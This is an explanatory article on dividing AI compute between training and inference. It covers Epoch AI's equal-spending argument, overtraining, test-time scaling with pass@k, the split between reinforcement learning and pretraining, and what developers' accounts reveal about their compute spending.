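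The result is therefore consistent with equal spending, but also with a developer putting 86% of its compute into inference. The groups also include models from different companies and dates, so some of the gap may come from better training methods.

The exchange rate also varies with the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On the tau2-bench benchmark, the smaller model gained more. When a smaller model gains little from extra tokens, its developer can't easily make up for less training with more inference.

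A theoretical result points the same way. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified linear model to divide a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts at inference. More training makes each additional attempt more useful, and until that effect levels off, the best split gives training more than a calculation with a constant exponent would.

### Objections

Epoch AI thinks the most plausible way for its conclusion to fail is that a developer uses every known method of saving inference compute and still spends most of its compute on inference. Overtraining alone, for example, can't shrink a model below about a seventh of its Chinchilla-optimal size, so it can cut inference compute at most about sevenfold. Epoch AI replies that researchers may find new methods, which is true but gives no reason to expect them in time.

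The proof also assumes that the developer knows future demand. Epoch AI concedes that this is false but doubts that it changes the broad result. The flat minimum supports that reply, as does the small loss from a wrong forecast in the 7B example. A hardware shortage is a stronger objection. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If a company can't serve all its users, each operation it saves is worth more than the rental price of that operation, because the company can use it to serve another customer. The company should therefore favor a smaller, longer-trained model than the formula recommends.

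Two other objections concern prices. A company buys most of its inference compute after training, when hardware is cheaper, so it may use more compute for inference. But limits on memory speed may lower utilization during inference. Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, because FLOP alone is a poor measure of inference capacity.

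Epoch AI replied that such effects would leave training and inference similar in size. That holds for money but not necessarily for compute. The proof also works in dollars, so spending on inference should be r times spending on training, whatever each operation costs. If inference operations cost half as much as training operations, equal spending buys twice as many of them. Under Sardana and Frankle's assumption of 1% utilization when generating output, it buys only about an eighteenth as many, and at 10% utilization a little more than half as many. A company that had divided its money optimally could therefore still have a large imbalance in FLOP.

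Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, and some from new, smaller models that replace old ones. If a developer replaces a model within months, the model serves fewer tokens, which weakens the case for overtraining it.

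### Increasing returns and the GATE model

The equal-spending argument takes the amount of useful work as given and looks for the cheapest way to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, asked instead how much work a growing stock of compute can do. They made two assumptions. With the same model, twice the inference compute produces twice the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. And training trades against inference at a constant rate. Together these imply that

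output is proportional to I × T^(1/r)

For a fixed total, this output is again highest when I/T = r. The new result is that output grows faster than the total. If r is 1, a developer who doubles both training and inference gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. A company can't get this gain from human workers, because it can't train one person and copy the result.

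Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns still increase even if developers can trade training compute for inference compute only while the ratio between them stays within fixed bounds, since a developer can expand both together. They accept that the process must end eventually, because producing a token takes some minimum amount of arithmetic. Under Sardana and Frankle's model, it would end much sooner for a fixed level of quality. Once overtraining has cut the compute needed per token to a seventh, any further gain has to come from another technique.

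Erdil and Besiroglu also apply the formula to an imagined economy in which AI systems manufacture computer chips and all the chips go back into AI. Each time the number of chips doubles, training compute doubles too, which raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that nothing else limits production, so it illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

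*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the world economy, includes a more limited version of the tradeoff. By default, 2 OOMs of inference replace one OOM of training, which corresponds to an r of 0.5. A task that would ideally need a training run ten times larger than any so far therefore takes 100 times the usual inference compute. The multiplier can't exceed 100,000, so inference can make up for a training run at most about 316 times too small. Beyond that limit, only a larger training run will automate the task.

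GATE also treats training as an investment. The compute used in the largest training run accumulates over time, and an imaginary planner decides each year how much to add to it and how much to use to run existing systems. A larger run reduces the compute needed for current tasks and makes new ones possible in later years. The planner therefore follows no fixed ratio, and may put more into training early on to increase later output.

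Timing matters when testing the equal-spending argument against a company's annual accounts, because the proof compares the compute used to train a model with the compute used to serve that same model over its lifetime. Suppose a company uses as much compute to serve each model as to train it, and each new model takes three times as much compute to train as the last. In a year when the company serves the old model while training the new one, training takes 75% of its compute.

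## Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and company accounts, 2024 to 2026

In Sardana and Frankle's analysis, training alone determines how good a model is, and inference only adds the compute needed to serve it. This description became less accurate in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. o1 was more likely to solve a mathematics problem when it used more tokens. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for extra inference compute used to get a better answer on a single task.

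In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues had found the same year that a smaller model with more test-time compute can outperform a larger one. They studied existing models, but a developer planning a new one also needs to know whether to train it differently if it will get many attempts at each problem.

### Training a model for many attempts

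Roberts and colleagues answer that question by extending the Chinchilla formula. They measure performance by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Their loss is the average of −log(pass@k) over a set of questions, and they model it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The new term, G/k^γ, shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Attempts cost compute, so they fix an inference budget, C_inf, for each token served. An attempt takes 2N FLOP per token, which gives

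k = C_inf / 2N

A model half the size therefore gets twice as many attempts. For a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla condition. The extra term favors a smaller model trained on more data, as inference demand does in Sardana and Frankle's version. A larger inference budget per question raises k and shrinks the term, so the formula, surprisingly, recommends somewhat less overtraining. But Roberts and colleagues found that their recommendations changed little across the budgets they tried.

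Roberts and colleagues also built a version that predicts accuracy directly. It has to allow for differences in difficulty, because extra attempts don't help on questions the model can never answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 65% if all the questions were equally hard, but the true figure is 45%. They therefore model the success rates as a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and make its shape depend on the model's loss.

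They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both, the optimal model is much smaller and more heavily overtrained than under Chinchilla. As a check, they refitted the formulas to 85 models trained at more usual ratios and predicted the results of 21 overtrained ones. The loss version had an average error of 2.8% and the accuracy version 8.4%.

They then compared real models trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at an inference budget (C_inf) of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. The numbers of attempts below were calculated as k = C_inf/2N, where N is the model's parameter count.

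| Task | Best overtrained model | Attempts | Pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | Attempts | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M | 12 | 14.6% | 901M | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| SciQ | 37M | 27 | 1.2% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |

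In the comparison on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the 37M model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the 455M model on about 21. The overtrained model also did better on the three tasks not shown. Fine-tuning, which can damage overtrained models, reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, but overtrained models still did better. On SciQ, a set of science questions, fine-tuning on the answers alone raised the scores to 66.8% for the best overtrained model and 57.6% for the Chinchilla-optimal one.

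The small models' advantage depends on having many more attempts, and pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt was correct. Someone with 27 candidate words for the end of a passage usually has no way to check them, and if they pick one at random, the extra attempts don't help. The result therefore applies best to work that a computer can check. All the models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiment.

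For a developer dividing its compute, there is a more basic gap. Roberts and colleagues fix the training and inference budgets separately, and the number of users appears nowhere, so their method can't say how much to move from one budget to the other. The missing step is short. Let M be the tokens the model would serve over its lifetime if it made one attempt at each request. The total is then 6ND + 2NkM, and minimizing the loss for a given total leaves the condition on N unchanged and adds

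inference / training = (γG/k^γ) / (βB/D^β)

The right-hand side is the rate at which more training data trades off against more attempts, so this is Epoch AI's rule again. That rate depends on how quickly extra attempts stop helping, which varies with the task.

In this formula, γ does not depend on how well the developer has trained the model. But in the linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, the failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b), and b rises with the number of training examples until it reaches a limit set by the hardest questions. The resulting rule is to use compute for training until b is close to its limit, and then for more attempts.

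The effect grows with the number of attempts the developer plans. Raising b by 0.1 halves the failures with 1,000 attempts, while it removes only about a fifth of them with 10. A developer planning heavy test-time compute therefore has more reason to train well first. The theory assumes a perfect checker, and the test of it that comes closest to a language model is a small experiment on school mathematics problems, so it supports training well first more strongly than it supports any particular split of compute.

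### Reinforcement learning and the three-way split

Reasoning models also changed training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, at 2N FLOP per token, even though it happens before the model has any users. A smaller model needs less compute for this stage too, so the tokens generated in reinforcement learning should count as inference demand in Sardana and Frankle's formula.

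Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and previously worked on AI hardware at Google, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026) that pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users should each process roughly the same number of tokens. He assumed that a developer should spend equal amounts on the three stages. Pretraining takes 6N FLOP per token and serving takes 2N, but Pope guessed that chips generating text run at about 30% of their efficiency in training, so a served token costs about 1.1 times as much as a pretraining token. A reinforcement learning token costs somewhat more, because the developer also trains on some of the model's attempts.

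Pope guessed that a leading company serves 500 million tokens a second, that one model handles about a tenth of them, and that a model stays in use for two months. Such a model would serve roughly 200 trillion tokens in total, so pretraining should use about 200 trillion as well. He also guessed that a leading model has about 100 billion active parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model that size would be trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 200 trillion would overtrain it 100-fold. The host had heard a rumor of 150 trillion training tokens, but he said it was not well sourced.

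The answer depends directly on these guesses, so half the traffic and twice the parameters would give 25-fold overtraining. The original guesses imply 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is at least close to the median of 1,640 for published mixture-of-experts models.

Pope started by assuming that a sum of two costs tends to be lowest where the costs are equal, which he called a heuristic. Under Epoch AI's rule, this is exact only when the exchange rate r is 1. If shifting compute into training raises the training cost as x^p and lowers the inference cost as x^(−q), r is p/q, so p must equal q, as in Pope's examples, such as x and 1/x. Similarly, an equal three-way split is exact only if a 1% increase in any of the three costs affects performance equally. The host suggested giving half to serving and a quarter to each stage of training, which Pope thought was as defensible as equal thirds.

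An equal three-way split of compute also doesn't imply 100-fold overtraining. If reinforcement learning and serving together use twice as much compute as pretraining, the parameter term in the loss condition should be three times the data term. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients and 200 trillion pretraining tokens, the best model would have about 600 billion active parameters, which is only 17-fold overtraining. A 100-billion-parameter model would minimize total compute if reinforcement learning and serving used 4.6 times as much as pretraining. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it shows that the hundredfold figure comes from the guess about model size rather than the equal split.

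Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* draws on two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that it takes a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from a 10-fold increase in inference compute.

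If that is treated as an exchange rate, r is 2, so a developer should spend twice as much on inference as on reinforcement learning. Villalobos and Atkinson's figure of 1.45 OOMs for repeated sampling with expensive checking can be used to add pretraining. If these rates were constant, the best split would be about 49% pretraining, 34% inference and 17% reinforcement learning. Pope's equal thirds would take about 9% more compute to reach the same performance, so the difference between the two splits matters less than it appears to.

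Ord was more pessimistic about future progress. Scaling up reinforcement learning at first took little extra compute because companies started from almost nothing. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%, but raising it from 100% to 1,000% multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which requires more compute every time the model is used.

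Epoch AI replied that the evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes are based on only a few data points. Better methods can also change the slopes. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope for o1's successors has doubled, r falls to 1, and training and inference should get equal amounts of compute.

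Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning productively. Training and inference compute are then partly complements, since more of one makes the other more useful. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do a task that it previously could not do with any amount of inference. For such a task there is no exchange rate between training and inference compute, and the o1 charts can't be used to work out how much compute a developer should devote to it.

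### What companies report spending

Company accounts can be used to check these predictions, although they divide compute between research and development (R&D) and serving customers, rather than between training and inference. Epoch AI compiled figures for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Longterm Wiki summarizes an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

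| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are the most reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. But both were small businesses with few customers to serve, and Z.ai's revenue for the half-year was $27 million.

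Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. It treated the entire cost of sales as compute, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. The total is plausible because Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.4 billion, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter.

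Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, gives firmer totals. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that cost, under $3 billion, went to serving customers. That would be at most 18% of revenue, compared with 60% in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. Serving may have become much more profitable, but some of the difference probably comes from how Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figure.

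OpenAI's more recent figures are less useful for this purpose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from audited accounts that reached the press. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, but that total doesn't separate research from serving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

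### Why R&D compute is not the training term

The accounts suggest that companies spend more on training than the equal-spending argument recommends, but that argument counts as training only the compute used to produce the model that customers use. R&D compute also covers experiments, failed runs and models that the company never releases. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, those uses probably accounted for most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If so, training the released models cost less than $2.5 billion, and the $2 billion spent on inference was at least 44% of the combined total.

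Experiments still cost money, and some make later models cheaper to run. But a company can use what it learns in every model that follows, so there is no obvious way to assign an experiment's cost to one model. R&D compute also includes a lot of inference, since reinforcement learning and testing require the model to generate text. Under Pope's equal three-way split, a company would report only a third of its compute as inference even if it ran no experiments.

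Growth lowers inference's reported share further, because a company serves older, cheaper models while it trains new ones. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, a company's budget doubles every six months. If it spends the same amount on training and serving each model, inference takes 33% of its total spending when serving comes an average of six months after training, and 20% when the gap is a year.

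Both corrections can be applied to Anthropic's 2025 figures. If half of the $4.1 billion spent on R&D compute went into final training runs, and the models in service had cost half as much to train as their successors, then the models in service cost about $1 billion to train. Serving them cost $2.7 billion, or 2.6 times as much. The same assumptions give a ratio of at most two for the first half of 2026. Both ratios are compatible with an exchange rate of 1 to 3, but they depend heavily on the share of R&D compute assumed to go into final runs, because Anthropic doesn't publish what those runs cost. If the share was only 13% in 2025, serving would have cost ten times as much as training.

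The accounts are better at ruling out the possibility that training took far more compute than inference. A model's training can't have cost more than the R&D budget that paid for it, and because the companies are growing, that budget was probably smaller than the current one. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, inference therefore probably took at least about 40% of the compute Anthropic spent on training and serving the models it had in use in 2025. Z.ai's 5% sets a much weaker lower limit on inference's share. Z.ai also releases many of its models for others to run, so outsiders pay for part of their inference.

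All these shares are in dollars, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. About $5 billion of that was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic said costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. If the company bought that capacity mainly to serve customers, inference would take a larger share of its spending than of its FLOP.
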